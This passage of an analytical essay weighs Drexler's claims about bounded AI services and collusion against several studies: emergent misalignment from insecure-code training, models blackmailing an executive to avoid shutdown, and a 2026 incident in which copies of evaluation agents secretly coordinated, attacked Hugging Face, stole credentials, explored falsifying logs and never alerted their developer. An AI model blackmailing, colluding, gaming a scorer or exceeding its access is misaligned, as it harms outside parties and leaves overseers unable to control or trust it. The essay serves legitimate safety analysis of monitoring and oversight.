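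If each of *N* critics has an independent chance *r* of exposing a deception, the deception survives with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. With fifty critics and a 10% chance each, that is about 0.5%. If the critics are copies that all react in the same way, fifty are no better than one, and the deception survives 90% of the time. The argument therefore depends on the critics being diverse. Automated checking is likewise less reliable when identical models share errors.

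Products built on copies of one model meet this condition poorly because the copies share a training history and differ only in their instructions and what they have read since they started. Even a critic model from another developer may not be fully independent, since models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote.

### One entity or millions of copies

In his 2023 post, Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and now leads the research nonprofit AI Futures Project, disagreed in the comments. He thought AI was moving toward a unified entity, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than a reader of Drexler's report would have expected.

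Kokotajlo pointed out that copies of ChatGPT have the same memories and, apart from the effect of the prompt, the same values. When OpenAI upgrades the model, every copy changes. He argued that people call a system many agents to allow for factions and power struggles inside it, and he saw nothing that would divide these copies. Nobody had ever doubted that an AGI could copy itself. In stories where "the AI" takes over the world, the phrase always meant many copies, coordinated well enough to count as one agent. The field could have developed Drexler's interchangeable modules, but it had produced three big laboratories with three big models.

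Barnett accepted that identical copies counted against Drexler, which had been part of the point of his post. But GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had described. Its values varied with the prompt, and it did not plot with other instances of itself to reach long-term goals. If some later GPT took over the world, Barnett expected millions of copies to form a coalition, but he didn't think it obvious that they would coordinate like a single agent. He added that one general model could still fill many specialized roles, as human assistants do.

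Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons, and that companies were already trying to build agents. He doubted that different prompts would set copies against each other, and he expected goals to come increasingly from a model's parameters, partly because developers were training models that way. He also accused Barnett of retreating to a weaker claim by requiring brain-like unity, when shared values and memories were what mattered. Barnett denied changing his position. He said that claiming a collection of GPT-4s would have no factions was speculative, because nobody had yet seen such a collection coordinate. Kokotajlo offered to make forecasts or bets and reassess in two years. He conceded that a world of millions of differently adapted models, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like Drexler's.

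Another participant proposed checking each model with one from a different lineage, erasing its memory after every subtask, and restricting messages between instances to leave no room for hidden signals. The participant warned that isolation fails if instances can browse the web and find what other instances have stored there.

### Experiments on unintended goals

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues tested whether training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior elsewhere. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training did not have this broad effect when the user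 in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

The control suggests that the model had learned more than a bad coding habit. One explanation is that it learned what kind of assistant would secretly sabotage a user. This is a problem for Drexler's view that training on bounded tasks would not naturally produce goals beyond them. However, the training examples were themselves harmful, which most bounded tasks are not. The rate of misaligned answers was also much lower, about 6%, on a larger set of questions chosen in advance. Misaligned answers are also weak evidence of a goal, because having a goal means acting to achieve it.

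In June 2025, Anthropic tested models' actions by giving sixteen models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account, usually with a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In other versions, either a conflict over goals or a threat of replacement could be enough to produce harmful behavior. When Anthropic removed both, the models almost always behaved well.

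Critics called the scenarios artificial. Anthropic had given the model the incriminating emails and removed easier alternatives, and it acknowledged that it had seen no such behavior in real use. A model might also treat an obviously staged scenario as fiction to complete. When Claude Opus 4 had to say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said yes and 6.5% of those where it said no. This difference makes the results harder to dismiss, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behavior.

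Drexler could accept much of this result, because his argument covers only goals that end, and many of the goals Anthropic assigned, such as promoting American industry, were open-ended. He would find it harder to explain the cases in which a threat of replacement was enough to produce it, without any conflict over goals.

### The events of July 2026

OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger test while measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and return a code as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. It had not applied all the safeguards that protect its public products.

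Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

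Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the codes without breaking in, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

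One unreleased research model did most of this. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* attributes only about 5% of the malicious activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it names. The agents met few of the conditions that Drexler thought would disrupt collusion:

| Drexler's condition | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collusion needs many participants | Hundreds took part, and each newcomer could add discoveries |
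| A few defectors can ruin it | Some agents refused, and the others carried on |
| The systems differ in history and objectives | Most were copies of one model trying to pass the same kind of test |
| Decisions are one-off and mostly hidden | Agents read each other's messages for days |
| The systems know little about their shared situation | The message board told them about it |

Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting OpenAI, the probability that none would do so is 0.99^1200, or about one in 170,000. Either the chance was far below 1%, or the copies' decisions were strongly correlated.

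The events mostly support Kokotajlo's expectation that different prompts would not divide the copies. Agents with different tasks shared discoveries and divided the work. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack. But the copies also disagreed, which Barnett's picture of a coalition allows. Some declined to join because they judged the attack unethical, some ignored requests to pause, and one tried to stop a transfer of private data.

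The disagreements did not always last. One agent stopped because it recognized that its instructions didn't cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and continued. The critics in Drexler's proposal were supposed to interrupt collusion, but in this case a message from a peer was enough to make an agent drop its objection.

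### Where the cooperation came from

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subagents through an official tool, and it believes the unauthorized communication grew out of this training. OpenAI's technical report says that serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did attempts to probe the systems around a task. In one training exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software library found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward for it.

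Rewards of this kind reverse Drexler's argument about wasted effort. Training had rewarded agents for getting around the limits of a bounded task, so they became more likely to do so when they met tasks they couldn't solve. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason.

The investigation itself lacked diverse critics. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the model's analysis, which Wijk called "very credulous". The researchers did not notice the model lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting they might have missed it.

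### Focused on the task and out of bounds

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. This fits Drexler's view that a system trained on tasks stays focused on them. The investigators describe no plan that went beyond the evaluation. Some agents also crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others, which is the opposite of self-preservation. Some researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. Their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no case of agents trying to fool people.

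Even so, the agents stole credentials, gained control of other people's computers and altered records, all for a test score. These are the intermediate steps that Bostrom feared, taken in pursuit of about as limited a goal as a developer can set. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, in a passage quoted by Axios, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* argues that the agents behaved as if nothing but the grader mattered, which would mean that their focus on the task caused the misconduct.

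OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents helping their peers even when this did nothing for their own tasks. Helping peers in this way is the clearest sign in these events of a goal that nobody had assigned. It was still closely tied to the evaluation, because the group was mainly trying to beat the scorer.

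Cotra, one of the three investigators, considered the incident more than halfway from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her personal judgment, and it depends on a forecast that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. She also thought the agents could have hidden their activity much better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. A reader answered that the agents might have been trying very hard to complete the task, without any rogue intent. That explanation is not very reassuring, since it would mean that intense effort on a limited task was enough to cause the attack.

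OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between peers. Other cases suggest that parts of the pattern are more common. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of test environments or fabricated results. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to a web research task. The finding is preliminary and rests on the agents' public posts, without their private reasoning.

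### The response and the evidence for outside checks

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all reported work involving the research model's family. Two days later it stopped training and running that model and the models derived from it. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

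OpenAI's tests after the incident suggest that outside checks help. With the instructions and scaffold of its public products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. A reviewing model shown records from the incident would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own estimates, and it improved the monitoring with hindsight. They are still consistent with Drexler's idea that a separate critic can catch what the participants won't report, since the reviewing model had a different job from the agents and wasn't on their message board.

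### The verdict on bounded systems

The claim that bounded systems need not seek power was wrong about what bounds do by default. Limited tasks kept the agents' ambitions small but didn't stop the agents from seizing resources that seemed useful before the deadline. Drexler argued that such systems would have nothing to gain by exceeding their limits, but these agents acted as if they did. That remains a problem for his argument even if, as a defender could say, OpenAI never properly bounded the agents because it failed to enforce the limits on their access. Safeguards may keep similar agents within bounds in ordinary products, but the safety would then come from the safeguards, whereas Drexler expected much of it to come from the task itself.

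The claim about collusion is *unresolved*. The agents cooperated, as Drexler's conditions would lead one to expect, since they were mostly copies of one model and no independent critic was watching them. Nobody has yet run a comparable test in which capable models from different lineages check each other. His prediction that developers would naturally prefer such diversity has *failed* so far, because running many copies of one model was more convenient.
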